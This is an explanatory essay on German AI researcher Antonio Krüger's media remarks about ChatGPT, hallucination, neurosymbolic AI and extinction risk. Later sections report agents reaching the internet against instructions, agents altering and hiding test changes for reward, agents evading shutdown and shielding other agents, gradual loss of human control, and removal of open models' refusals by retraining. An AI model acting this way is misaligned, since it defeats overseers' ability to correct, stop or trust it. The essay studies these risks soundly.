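# Antonio Krüger on ChatGPT and generative AI in the German media

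## Who Krüger is and why German media ask him about AI

Antonio Krüger is a German computer scientist who heads the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (Deutsches Forschungszentrum für Künstliche Intelligenz, DFKI). Since the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, German broadcasters, newspapers and technology sites have interviewed him about what such systems can do, how dangerous they are and whether Europe can still build its own. He also represents Germany on the expert panel of the International AI Safety Report, a yearly review of the science of AI risk led by Yoshua Bengio.

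Krüger's field is human-machine interaction, which studies how people use computers and how computers can adapt to them. He does not specialise in building chatbots. He studied at Saarland University, took his doctorate there in 1999 and has been a professor there since 2009, according to his official DFKI biography, *Antonio Krüger*. He leads DFKI and its department for cognitive assistants. In *The AI companion*, an interview with the magazine for diplomats Diplomatisches Magazin, he summed up the department's work as an AI companion that supports people in many situations of their lives. His public remarks reflect this background and tend to start from the user and what the user can reasonably expect of a tool.

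German media ask Krüger about AI largely because of his official roles. He sat on the inquiry commission that the Bundestag, the German parliament, set up to advise it on AI. He belongs to the senate of acatech, the national academy of engineering, and in 2025 he chaired the scientific committee of the country's publicly funded AI centres. The federal government picked him for the safety report, and he was one of 96 experts involved in the January 2025 edition, according to DFKI's *AI Safety Report published as a prelude to the AI Action Summit*. DFKI also encourages media interest in him. Its page on him gives a press contact and lists the subjects he discusses with journalists, including industrial AI, Europe's competitiveness and AI safety.

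### DFKI, its owners and its money

DFKI, founded in 1988, is a non-profit company that the state and private industry run together. It has 29 research areas at sites including Kaiserslautern, Saarbrücken, Bremen and Darmstadt, according to the 2026 profile in DFKI's *How AI orients to the real world*. It mostly does applied research, developing prototypes, product functions and patentable inventions. An older DFKI profile lists about 930 staff and 630 graduate students working on more than 560 projects.

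A shareholder list that DFKI published some years ago includes Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, Intel, SAP, BMW, Volkswagen and Deutsche Telekom, as well as the Fraunhofer research organisation and the universities of Saarland, Bremen and Kaiserslautern-Landau. Companies, the federal research ministry and five German states have seats on its supervisory board.

DFKI's income comes from the European Union, federal ministries, the states, the German Research Foundation and contracts with industry. The most relevant part for reading Krüger's interviews is the money DFKI receives as a member of Germany's network of AI competence centres, which also includes five university centres. Since July 2022, the university centres have shared up to 50 million euros a year in institutional funding, which is a standing budget. DFKI receives up to 11 million euros a year, which it describes as project funding.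 Funding of that kind ends with the project, and the recipient has to win it again.

So when Krüger calls for more public spending on AI research, he is also speaking for DFKI, which applies for such funding. He was open about this in March 2021, when he told journalists that DFKI depended heavily on the federal government's AI funding. The Deutscher Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026) shows that DFKI has also been listed in the parliament's register of lobbyists since February 2022, as a research institution. Newspaper interviews rarely have room for this background.

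In DFKI's *2026 International AI Safety Report published* (2026), Krüger calls for a German AI safety institute to advise the government. He adds that research into trustworthy AI, meaning AI that is reliable, explainable, fair and open to human oversight, will lead to safe systems only if investment in European infrastructure and research follows. DFKI does this kind of research. He may well be right, since people who run laboratories usually know what they could do with more money, but they also have an interest in getting it. His claims about the abilities and failures of AI systems can be compared with tests, but on how much Germany should spend, and on whom, it is worth finding a second opinion from someone who isn't seeking funding for an institute.

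Listeners should also know that DFKI's shareholders include large technology companies, though this doesn't prove that the owners influence what Krüger says. Deutsche Telekom is one of them. DFKI's *New AI infrastructure for industrial value creation in Germany* reports that when Telekom opened a large AI computing centre in Munich, Krüger went on the company's own podcast and called the opening very good news for research. Google and Microsoft are also shareholders, and both build systems that European AI law regulates.

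### Language models, generative AI and agents

Journalists mostly ask Krüger about language models. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. It is trained to predict the next piece of a text, which is a word or part of a word. In training, the network receives a stretch of text and gives every possible next piece a probability. An algorithm then adjusts the numbers slightly so that the piece that really came next would have received a higher probability. This process repeats across an enormous quantity of text.

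To produce text, the model runs the same prediction in a loop. It reads what the user has typed, computes the probabilities, picks a likely piece, adds it to the end and begins again with the longer text. Mathematically, the probability of a whole text is a product of such steps:

P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

where each w is one piece and the bar means "given what came before". After the words "The capital of Saarland is", a well-trained model puts nearly all the probability on "Saarbrücken". Nothing in the loop itself looks the answer up, although many chatbots can now search the web as well. The computational linguist Henning Wachsmuth gave much the same account for lay readers in TRR 318's *How impressively ChatGPT works is still astonishing even to me*: the model has learned from billions of texts which words typically follow one another. ChatGPT is a model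 of this kind with further training, partly on people's ratings of its answers, which makes it respond like a partner in conversation.

Generative AI is the broader category of systems that produce new text, images, sound, video or code from patterns learned in training data. It includes image generators such as Midjourney, but not a program that sorts X-rays into healthy and suspicious. The International AI Safety Report instead uses the term general-purpose AI, for systems that can do many kinds of task. An AI agent is built on a model and does more than a chatbot. It carries out steps itself, for instance by using a web browser or other software, so it can act on a mistake before anybody has read it.

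The principle behind ChatGPT was already known when it was released in November 2022. Researchers had been discussing GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, for two years. Officials had been slower to take an interest, judging by an anecdote in Science Media Center Germany's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2021), the transcript of a press briefing where Krüger also spoke. Kristian Kersting, who leads machine-learning research at the Technical University of Darmstadt, said he had asked ministries about investing in computing infrastructure. Some replied that Germany did not really need models like GPT-3, since Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, could already do that.

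ChatGPT let anyone use a language model through a simple chat window. No app had ever spread so fast, according to *3 Jahre ChatGPT*, a review by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, the political foundation close to Germany's Christian Democrats. Germany came to have more paying subscribers than any other country in Europe, though its companies continued to experiment with the technology more than they planned around it. By 21 April 2023, less than five months after the release, parliament's office for technology assessment had published a background paper, *ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung* (Albrecht, 2023). Krüger co-authored *Cybernation Deutschland* (Binnig, Peters and colleagues, 2025), a strategy paper for a national AI infrastructure. It traces AI's emergence as the central digital technology to OpenAI's 2022 release of GPT-3.5, the model family behind the first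 ChatGPT.

### What he said before ChatGPT

The briefing of 17 March 2021 shows where Krüger stood before ChatGPT was released. The Science Media Center, which puts journalists in touch with researchers, had invited Professors Krüger, Kersting and Matthias Bethge of Tübingen to discuss AI research and its funding in Germany. The federal government had just raised its planned AI spending up to 2025 from three billion euros to five billion.

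Krüger spoke mostly about Europe. He said German funding was among the best on the continent, but funding at the European level was plainly missing. Researchers had founded two networks themselves, ELLIS for top-level machine learning and CLAIRE for the full range of European AI laboratories. DFKI had helped to found CLAIRE, and neither network had official support. He called the results of Franco-German cooperation very meagre, given what the two governments had promised. He doubted that Europe needed one large AI laboratory modelled on CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva. He wanted an alliance of a few top institutions that could attract talent from around the world, and he opposed spreading money thinly across the continent. DFKI would be an obvious candidate for such an alliance. He also agreed with Kersting that Germany had to catch up in computing power, and he wanted AI specialists,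 rather than the established supercomputing centres, to run the machines.

He made two technical points, which matter more for his later interviews. One was about trust. He said that if AI is a tool that assists people, the question is always how far they can trust it, and that the more complex the help, the harder that trust is to guarantee. His example was a radiologist or family doctor who uses an AI diagnosis tool and has to explain the result to a patient. The tool must be able to give reasons for its findings, he argued, or people will neither trust it nor use it. This is sensible, but an explanation can win a doctor's confidence without being correct.

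Krüger also said that powerful AI systems of the future would combine a machine-learning core with quite different components. He was partly right, since today's agents do combine a model with search, software tools and checks. But the advance the public noticed in 2022 came mostly from larger models and better ways of training them. At the briefing, Kersting pressed for investment in such models and argued that Europe had to keep up with GPT-3 to be able to change it. Krüger did not bring up language models himself.

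The following year, Krüger wrote about everyday AI at more length in *KI-Standort Deutschland* (Krüger, 2022), published in the June 2022 issue of the Handelsblatt Journal, a business supplement. He took up a German saying from the 1970s, "electricity comes out of the socket", which people used ironically about consumers who happily used power without knowing how it was produced, and who therefore worried too little about nuclear plants. Krüger drew a milder lesson from it. People can use a hairdryer without understanding power stations, as long as they know how to handle it, and parents who know that sockets are dangerous fit them with child guards. In the same way, AI users don't need to understand neural networks, but they do need to judge whether the tool suits the purpose, just as, in his example, they wouldn't peel asparagus with a spoon.

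He then limited the comparison. Dictation software works like a hairdryer because the speaker knows what she said, so she can check the text and decide whether to use it. Krüger called this arrangement "human in the loop", meaning that a person in the chain of decisions can approve or veto. A self-driving car is fundamentally different. It has to brake or steer before it could ask anyone, so its passenger has to trust it as blindly as a train passenger trusts the driver. The train driver at least has an interest in staying alive. A machine, Krüger wrote, has no idea of self-interest, works with empty concepts, and has sensors but no inner senses. He asserted this more than he argued for it. Kersting had been more careful at the briefing, where he called it an open question what consciousness would mean in mathematical terms.

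ChatGPT fits neither of his two cases well. As with dictation, there is usually time to check what it writes. But people often ask a chatbot a question because they do not know the answer, and then they cannot tell whether its answer is right just by reading it. Someone who asks it to shorten her own letter can judge the result, as she can with a hairdryer. If she asks about a drug interaction, she is more like the passenger in the car, except that she may not notice that she has given up control. Krüger's test, whether users can judge the quality of the result, therefore turned out to be more useful than his examples. The article also demands transparent AI, yet says that most people rightly do not care how their phone turns speech into text. The test reconciles these claims, because explanations matter most when users cannot check the output.

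In one passage, Krüger wrote that voice assistants had improved steadily for more than ten years but had not met people's hopes for conversation with them, and that nobody should expect a speech recogniser to understand the words it writes down. This was a fair description of the assistants of mid-2022, but it was out of date five months later, when the public had a machine that could keep up a conversation on nearly any subject, whether or not it understood what was said.

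In the same article, Krüger discussed the AI Act, the European Union's law on AI, which was then still a draft. He welcomed special certification for high-risk uses as long as it pushed developers towards transparency and protected users, but warned that the law would be a "real disaster" for Europe's knowledge economy if it restricted innovation too much. That August, the policy news service Table.Media published an interview with him about the law under the headline "Regulation must not stifle innovation" (*Antonio Krüger*, 2022).

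### Selected media appearances since late 2022

The dates follow notices posted by his university.

- June 2023: the technology site ComputerBase, on the risks of ChatGPT and image generators and on sensible regulation, announced in Saarland Informatics Campus' *Warum KI nicht die Menschheit auslöscht und wieso Open Source hilft* (2023).
- Spring 2025: the Bavarian public broadcaster's news service BR24, for its programme "Possoch klärt", on whether AI is destroying our future, noted by Saarland University (2025).
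- May 2025: the newspaper Schwäbische, on Germany's position in the global AI race, noted by Saarland University (2025).
- Autumn 2025: ZDFheute, the news service of the national public broadcaster ZDF, on AI infrastructure and Europe's chances of catching up with the United States, noted by Saarland University (2025).

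## Why he calls unreliable AI the greatest danger

On 29 January 2025, the day the final International AI Safety Report came out, DFKI published a short comment from Krüger. He called the report a good and comprehensive assessment of the risks and said, "I see the greatest danger in faulty AI systems." AI that does not function in our interests, he added, could have "a creeping influence on society" once it is an important part of everyday life.

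He gave no example and did not explain his reasoning, but it is easy enough to reconstruct. AI systems make mistakes that look like correct answers, and people use these systems so often that they stop checking, so few users notice the mistakes. Since millions of people consult the same few systems, small distortions add up and affect what a society believes and decides.

The adding up needs some explanation, because people got bad advice from neighbours, newspapers and doctors long before there were chatbots. Suppose n people ask for advice, and the advice that person i gets is off by b + eᵢ. Here b is a slant that all the advice has in common, and eᵢ is an individual error, as likely to go one way as the other. The average error across the group is then

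b + (e₁ + … + eₙ) / n

If the individual errors are independent, they largely cancel in a big group, and the second term shrinks towards zero. The common slant b stays the same however many people ask. With thousands of different advisers, b is probably small, because their slants differ too. If everyone asks the same chatbot, b is that chatbot's slant. The best reason to take Krüger's word "creeping" seriously is that each answer might be off by too little for anyone to object, and the group would still end up in a different place.

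A speaker at a March 2023 briefing, transcribed in Science Media Center's *Sprachmodelle, Robotik, Mensch-Maschine-Interaktion*, said users miss the errors because a language model states things so confidently that people assume they must be right. The speaker added that the model cannot judge how certain it should be, and that people rarely meet anyone, apart from the occasional fraudster, who speaks with complete confidence and is completely wrong.

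Anne Lauscher, professor of trustworthy AI in Hamburg, addressed this reliance at a later briefing, Science Media Center's *Große Sprachmodelle* (2026). She argued that as people use these systems for work and personal advice, the systems gain influence over people's decisions and thinking. She said researchers can still measure gender bias in the best models, and that the models work differently for people who speak a dialect. Kristian Kersting, who had spoken alongside Krüger in 2021, wondered whether the bias might be shrinking and how it compares with society's own. He also said that the evidence on actual harm to society is still at an early stage. So the last step of Krüger's argument is plausible, but his claim that unreliable AI is the greatest danger remains a judgement, because researchers have barely begun to measure the harm.

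### How a language model comes to hallucinate

A hallucination is a fluent output that states something false or invented as if it were fact. It comes out of the same loop that produces correct answers. Suppose someone asks a chatbot without web search when the fire station in Niederquellbach opened. The village is made up, but imagine that it exists and that the training texts mention it twice, never with its fire station. The model has produced "The fire station in Niederquellbach opened in" and now computes what comes next. To keep things simple, treat a year as a single piece of text:

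- 1954: 4%
- 1926: 3%
- 1961: 3%
- 1908: 2%
- all other years together: 85%
- anything that isn't a year: 3%

The training texts contained a great many sentences of this form, and nearly all had a year in that position. The model therefore assigns a total of 97% probability to years but has almost no information about which year is correct. The loop still has to select something, and it might select 1954. The user sees a sentence that looks just like the one about the capital of Saarland, where one answer had nearly all the probability, but doesn't see the probabilities that distinguish the two cases.

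The problem then grows, because the model has to continue a text that contains the guess. After "1954", a remark about rebuilding after the war becomes quite likely, so the model may well add one. As the model adds details that fit the guess, the answer seems better researched.

Further training can teach a model to answer "I don't know" or run a search instead of guessing. How well this works depends on what the training rewards. If a test gives one point for the right year and nothing for "I don't know", guessing 1954 earns 0.04 points on average, so training on that test favours guessing. If the test also takes away a point for a wrong answer, the guess earns 0.04 − 0.96 = −0.92 points on average, and "I don't know" scores higher.

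In DFKI's *Vertrauenswürdige KI und Sprachtechnologie*, published after the AI Act took effect in August 2024, Krüger wrote that language models often meet the requirements for trustworthiness only to a small degree, which severely limits their use in medicine and law. He attributed this to providers keeping their models' parameters, training data and training methods closed. Openness would help outsiders examine the models, but a model with public parameters would still have given 1954 as the year the fire station opened. His DFKI colleague André Meyer-Vitali comes closer to the cause in the same issue, writing that deep learning maps complex statistical relationships without building any real understanding of the problem. Whether the models understand anything is disputed, but even a system with excellent understanding could not supply a date it had never been given.

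### Faults that look like good advice

Hallucination is only one way for an answer to go wrong. In its own summary of the safety report, DFKI also lists bias, missing context and ignorance of causes. (This list comes from the report. Krüger's comment mentions only "faulty" systems.)

A woman might ask a chatbot why she sleeps badly. If it cites a study that does not exist, it has hallucinated. If its advice assumes an American working day and health system because so much of its training text is American, it is biased. It may also lack context and recommend a herbal remedy without asking what other medicines she takes, which could be fine for most people but dangerous for her. Or it may confuse correlation with cause and tell her that sleeping pills cause bad nights because people who take them report more bad nights, when those people take the pills because they already sleep badly.

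Bias probably matters more than hallucination for the gradual influence that worries Krüger. Anyone can search for an invented study and find that it doesn't exist. But a biased answer may consist entirely of true sentences, and its slant shows only when someone compares many answers. Researchers at DFKI in Darmstadt compared answers across languages and found that a model's answers to safety-critical questions differed significantly depending on the language of the question, which someone who asks only in German could not notice.

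Krüger's wording also covers more than errors. In the German original, DFKI's *AI Safety Report erscheint als Auftakt zum AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he speaks of AI that does not work "in unserem Sinne", roughly "as we would want". Jonas Geiping, who studies the safety of language models in Tübingen, used much the same words at the Science Media Center briefing in 2026. His example was an AI agent that is told to solve a task without going online, but finds a back door to the internet because nothing technically prevents it. Such an agent is good at its task and still does what its user ruled out. Geiping linked that summer's incidents of this kind to growing ability, since models from half a year earlier could not have worked on the problem for long enough. If "faulty" covers these cases, more capable models won't necessarily reduce the danger, even leaving aside a full loss of control.

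### The remedy he proposes

In his comment, Krüger also recommends a technical remedy, neurosymbolic systems, which he thinks could make AI much more reliable. He describes them as combining "data-driven building blocks and formalized world knowledge". The data-driven part is a learned network, such as a language model, and the formalised knowledge is a set of facts and rules in a notation that a program can reason with.

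Suppose a man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks whether he can take ibuprofen for a headache. A neurosymbolic system could handle the question like this:

1. The learned component turns his sentence into a formal query: interaction(ibuprofen, warfarin)?
2. A reasoning program looks up both drugs in the knowledge base. Ibuprofen belongs to a class of anti-inflammatory painkillers, and warfarin belongs to the anticoagulants.
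3. The program finds a rule that applies to both: painkiller_of_this_class(x) and anticoagulant(y) → higher_bleeding_risk(x, y). It derives a warning.
4. The learned component puts the warning into plain language and attaches the rule, so that a pharmacist can check it.

The same query produces the same warning every time, and the second and third steps do not use word probabilities. If the knowledge base has no entry for a drug, the program can report the gap, provided its builders made sure that it does not treat a missing entry as a sign that there is no danger.

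The learned component can still make mistakes when it translates a question into a query or puts the result into words. If it misreads a brand name, the program will draw correct conclusions about the wrong drug. If 98% of the queries and 99% of the worded results are correct, and the errors are independent, the whole chain works about 97% of the time, even with a perfect knowledge base. But engineers at least know which steps to test.

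*Hybride KI*, a paper from the German expert network Plattform Lernende Systeme, makes a similar case. Its motto is that nobody needs to extract from data what humanity already knows. It describes the approach as most promising in fields that need safe and exact results, such as medicine and quality control, but acknowledges that these systems are complex and that developers lack guidelines and benchmarks for them. Krüger also has an institutional interest in the approach, since DFKI is a partner in a Saarbrücken research group on such models. The German Research Foundation is giving the group about 7.5 million euros over five years, according to the science news service idw.

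The bigger difficulty is that for many questions nobody can write the knowledge base. Kersting, who works on neurosymbolic AI himself, suggested at the 2026 briefing that people try listing the conditions for a car to start. The battery must be charged and the tank must have fuel, but people keep thinking of more conditions. AI researchers have known this for decades as the qualification problem. People also ask chatbots harder questions that no database of agreed facts and rules settles, such as whether to leave a husband, how strict to be with a teenager or which party has the better pension policy.

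A chatbot would gradually influence a society through those same questions. So the remedy works best in fields where experts already agree on the answers, and it does least to reduce the danger Krüger ranked first.

### How reliable the best models are now

He made this statement in January 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. One asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

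The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. The researchers also grouped the questions into families of four close variants and tested whether a model succeeded consistently across the variants and across repeated tries. By that standard, the same five models averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five reached 100% when one success in several tries was enough, so they could solve the tasks but did not do so every time.

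Part of this drop is arithmetic, since something that works 97% of the time works four times in a row only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The questions also don't represent everyday use, because the researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries and the failure would look absurd. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so someone who only types text would probably see fewer errors. But not everybody uses the five best models, and in the weakest of the 18, the gap between succeeding once and succeeding consistently was 80 percentage points.

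These results support the first step of Krüger's argument, that AI systems make mistakes, even for the best models of late 2026. The models' high scores may also strengthen the second step. Users soon learn to check a tool that fails every third time, but most will stop checking one that is right 97 times out of 100, and they will miss the other three. The test was not designed to measure how errors such as miscounted mugs affect society.

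### Progress without hand-built knowledge

The progress of the past few years is a problem for Krüger's remedy. Most of it has come from larger models and better training, as ChatGPT itself did, and little from people writing down facts and rules. Even Fraunhofer INT's *Neurosymbolische Künstliche Intelligenz*, which sees promise in the combined approach, credits the recent advances essentially to neural networks with many layers and very many parameters. Geiping likewise told the Science Media Center briefing that the breakthrough in mathematics over the previous two years came from reinforcement learning, in which a model works through a great many practice problems and receives a reward for solving them. He added that rules cannot simply be written into a network one to one.

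Kersting would not go that far. His group has built a system that screens training images against a written policy on what counts as unsafe, and other work uses logical rules to increase or decrease activity inside a network. Lauscher agreed that such steering is possible to a degree, but called the methods brittle and warned of side effects.

Plattform Lernende Systeme claimed that further scaling could not solve the fundamental problems of large models. Learned systems have got much further in mathematics than that claim would suggest, though partly because of new training methods. The platform is more convincing when it points out that some of AI's best-known successes were hybrid systems all along.

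Both camps can cite the most impressive recent example. On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic. It is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran four checks of his own on all 175,187 files and found no errors.

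A learned system helped to find this proof, which no knowledge base could have supplied. But mathematicians and programmers built the checker by hand, and it applies fixed rules. It rejects any step that does not follow, so a hallucinated step could not have survived. People used formal knowledge to test the model's output, rather than feeding it into the model as in the ibuprofen example. In a narrow field, that makes the results about as reliable as anyone could ask for.

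People also had to make sure that the computer was checking the right statement. A checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement means what mathematicians think it means. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) stresses that experts had carefully vetted the formal version of the hypothesis, and that two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it.

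The proof also complicates Krüger's earlier demand that an AI tool give reasons if people are to trust it, because a strict enough check can evidently justify trust before anyone can explain the result. Mathematicians accepted the proof within a day, but a readable explanation is still being written. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide to the argument rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright.

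Such checks are rare outside mathematics and parts of programming. No program can certify that advice about a marriage is sound or that a summary of a pension debate is fair. But researchers can estimate the common slant by putting the same questions to a chatbot in different languages and on behalf of different kinds of people, and repeating this whenever the company changes the model. At the briefing, Lauscher called for more independent tests, and the safety report recommends monitoring AI systems while they are in use. Testing and monitoring address the danger Krüger described more directly than building a new kind of AI does.

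## Why he rejects the claim that AI will wipe out humanity

Two public appeals in the spring of 2023 brought human extinction into the debate about ChatGPT. On 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from technology, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems than GPT-4 for at least six months. On 30 May another American non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, co-author of the best-known AI textbook, signed both appeals. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed only the second.

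Krüger's interview with ComputerBase came out about two weeks later. The Saarland Informatics Campus announced it under a headline that translates as "Why AI doesn't wipe out humanity and why open source helps". Editors usually write headlines, so the blunt wording may not be Krüger's, but it fits what he said later. According to Saarland University, he answered no when BR24 asked him in spring 2025 whether AI is killing our future.

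Some of Krüger's close colleagues disagreed. Holger Hoos, an AI professor in Aachen, signed the pause letter. Hoos co-founded CLAIRE, the research network that DFKI helped to set up, and Krüger sits on the advisory board of Aachen's AI centre.

The headline does not necessarily contradict the extinction statement, whose signatories claimed only that AI might wipe out humanity. Someone who puts the risk at 1% can truthfully say that AI will probably not kill everyone and still make the risk a priority, because 1% of eight billion people is 80 million expected deaths. To reject the statement, Krüger would need to hold that the risk is negligible or that nobody can usefully work on it now, and the headline alone doesn't commit him to either view.

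### Why the estimates differ so much

Extinction would require several things to go wrong in a row. People would have to build a system capable enough to be dangerous (call this C), the system would have to pursue aims that people do not want (A), people would have to lose control of it for good (L), and the result would have to kill everyone (E). The probability of the whole chain is

P(extinction) = P(C) × P(A | C) × P(L | C, A) × P(E | C, A, L)

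where the bar again means "given". Suppose a sceptic puts the four numbers at 80%, 40%, 30% and 10%. The product is about 1%. A more worried colleague who chooses 90%, 70%, 70% and 50% gets 22%. The two differ moderately at each step, and neither holds a wild view on any of them, yet one result is more than twenty times the other.

The published figures vary just as widely. In an interview with the business newspaper Handelsblatt (2026), Russell said yes when asked whether the probability was really as high as 50%. He gave no calculation but pointed to Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI and puts the risk between 5% and 50%.

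Thilo Hagendorff, who leads a research group on AI safety in Stuttgart, calls such numbers pseudo-precision. He argues in *Verlangsamte KI-Forschung nötig?*, a collection of expert statements (Hagendorff, Hennig et al., 2026), that no procedure leads to ten percent. He is right, but no procedure leads to zero either, so his point also counts against confident denial. The reasons on each side can be examined, however. Krüger gave several of his in other contexts, and they bear directly on the second and third steps of the chain.

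### Whether a machine needs interests of its own

In his 2022 article on everyday AI, Krüger wrote that a machine has no idea of self-interest. If that is true, one can argue that a machine wants nothing and so has no reason to fight people for control. This is a good answer to films in which a computer becomes conscious and starts to hate its makers.

Krüger's argument is a weaker answer to Russell, whose worry does not depend on AI hating people. Russell told Handelsblatt that if people build systems more powerful than themselves without being able to control them, they lose any say over their own existence, as chimpanzees have with humans. Humans harmed chimpanzees without setting out to, because they wanted timber and farmland from the places where chimpanzees lived.

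A system can also come to resist control because of how people train it, even if it doesn't care about itself. For example, an agent that repairs software might earn a reward whenever the program passes its tests. It can fix the fault, or it can alter the tests so that the faulty program passes. If altering the tests is easier and nobody notices, training strengthens that habit. If a supervisor sometimes notices and takes the reward away, hiding the change earns more, so training can strengthen that too. Paul Christiano, who pioneered training AI on human feedback, has this kind of problem in mind. In November 2026 he told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years, as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). The worry is that training rewards models for high scores rather than for real help, and that they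 are learning to game the grading.

Hagendorff reports that some of this behaviour has already appeared in experiments, where agents have got around shutdown commands, protected other agents from being shut down and pursued goals beyond their assignments. A defender of Krüger could reply that evading a command in an experiment is much easier than surviving against determined people, who own the computers and the power stations. That reply is fair for now, but it relies on the limits of today's systems and no longer on their lack of self-interest.

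Krüger used self-interest to explain why passengers can trust a train driver, who at least wants to stay alive. By that reasoning, a machine without self-interest lacks one of the things that make people safe to rely on, so his example also counts against his argument.

### How people could lose control gradually

Krüger's preferred safeguard is the human in the loop. As long as that person can really say no, the third step of the chain fails. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Hagendorff considers a sudden takeover unlikely, but thinks a series of small incidents is likely to leave people with a little less control each time.

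A city could hand its waterworks over to an AI agent without anyone ever voting to do so. In the first year, the agent reads the sensors and recommends which valves to open, and an engineer decides. Its advice is nearly always good, so in the second year it opens the valves itself and the engineer reads a daily log. In the third year, the log is too long to read. In the fifth, the engineer retires and the city does not replace her. By then the agent also orders parts and schedules repairs. The off switch still works, but nobody dares to use it because half the city would lose its water. Each step saved money and seemed reasonable.

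Nobody in this story acts maliciously and humanity does not go extinct, but the human in the loop can keep a formal role after losing the ability to intervene. There is some evidence that skills weaken in this way. DFKI's summary of the 2026 safety report mentions doctors who became less attentive and less able to detect tumours after working with AI assistance, though a doctor in that position still signs off the diagnosis.

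EFF, an American digital rights group, offers the best support for Krüger's confidence. It argues that people are the ones who teach AI how to operate and give it control over weapons and military escalation, and adds, "We could just not." This is true of missiles, where a government makes a deliberate decision, but it is less reassuring about waterworks, where people hand over control through many small decisions, mostly under pressure to cut costs.

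Hagendorff's account is surprisingly close to Krüger's. Hagendorff calls the loss of control "creeping", the word Krüger used for the influence of faulty systems. If people hand over decisions to systems whose errors they no longer notice, the everyday danger Krüger describes could be an early stage of the one he plays down.

### Whether present harms should come first

Many German critics of the 2023 appeals argued that talk about extinction distracts from harm that is already happening. At a briefing on 1 December 2023, transcribed in Science Media Center Germany's *AGI und Alignment* (2023), the host listed the harms critics usually cited: biased systems, poor conditions for the workers who label training data, and the market power of a few companies. The host said these problems remained unsolved and some had got worse, but the public debate had matured enough for people to discuss superintelligence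 without obscuring them.

Krüger ranks the dangers much as these critics do, and his ranking makes sense for a research institute with a limited budget, because engineers can measure and reduce a diagnosis tool's mistakes but can't run a trial of human extinction. But a danger's priority depends on how likely it is, how bad it would be and how long it takes to prepare for. For the same reasons, a town may build a dyke against a flood that might not come for a century, even though it has potholes to repair every year.

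The two kinds of work also overlap. A test that reveals when an agent ignores instructions is as useful to someone worried about AI takeover as it is to a company whose agent deletes customer files. They compete more for legislation and public attention, since a minister may have time for only one AI bill.

### Whether anyone could stop it

Krüger apparently thinks the pause letter asked for something impossible. "The advance of AI is unstoppable," he says in an undated statement on his DFKI page, where he calls research the key to developing AI responsibly. If he is right, a country that pauses falls behind, and its researchers lose their influence on how the technology develops. The leading laboratories kept training larger models after March 2023, which seems to support his view.

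But the letter concerned only training runs beyond GPT-4, which few companies could afford, and did not ask anyone to stop AI as a whole. Russell has made a similar distinction about a later letter, from the December before his interview, on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. He told Handelsblatt that he and the other signatories had not meant it as a ban, but wanted AGI to come only once someone knows how to make it safe.

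By September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and one of the people in the AI race, wanted to slow down. He called for outside teams to have almost unrestricted access to the leading American companies' development and safety work, for common rules among democracies, and for worldwide coordination of the pace of development, including a possible halt if risks appear. He also suggested a certificate for dangerous abilities. For example, a model that can break out of its test environment would need proof that it is very unlikely to do so. OpenAI and Google agreed with much of this.

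The Science Media Center asked nine researchers, including Hoos, about the plan. According to the centre's summary, they found the proposals sensible but unfinished, and thought the risks were real but could hardly be quantified. Hagendorff doubted that the plan could work because Amodei ties it to the United States extending its lead over China, and an arms race is hard to reconcile with a coordinated slowdown. His doubt gives some support to Krüger's term "unstoppable". Still, industry leaders are discussing terms for slowing down, so the pace looks more like a political choice than something inevitable.

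### What open models change

The other half of the ComputerBase headline was that open source helps. In AI, a model is often called open if anybody can download its parameters, though stricter definitions also require the code and information about the training data. In 2024 Krüger complained about the secrecy of language model providers, which is one reason for openness.

Openness does help outsiders find faults. A company can change a closed chatbot at any time, so a researcher who found a bias in March may be testing a different system in April. With a downloaded model, she can repeat the test on the same version, look at the activity inside the network and publish everything another laboratory needs to check her work. A hospital can run the model on its own computers without sending patients' data abroad. Institutes like DFKI can also adapt open models without paying to train one from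 scratch.

EFF defends open AI on democratic grounds. It objects to a report for the US State Department that, by EFF's account, recommended making it a crime to publish the inner workings of AI. The systems that governments use on their citizens would then remain closed to inspection. Koth, in *KI Innovation beruht auf Commons nicht Big Tech*, adds an economic argument. He claims that a model becomes more capable and innovative the more closely its builders fit it to a particular use, while unspecialised models produce only superficial text. Open software and shared datasets would therefore be a real alternative to the large companies. The claim about superficial text now looks wrong, since Alpöge used Claude, a general model, to find his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Rubinstein's checks confirmed. Small open models can still be cheaper and easier to test for a narrow job.

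Downloading a model also lets people remove its safeguards. Its trained refusal to help with crimes is stored in the same adjustable numbers as everything else it has learned, so anyone with the file can remove that refusal with a little more training. If the company discovers a dangerous ability after release, it can block a closed model for all users at once, but it cannot recall downloaded copies or see what people do with them. This matters more as the models improve. According to DFKI's summary, the 2026 safety report describes a growing use of AI in cyberattacks and a legitimate concern that expert-level answers could help people develop biological or chemical weapons.

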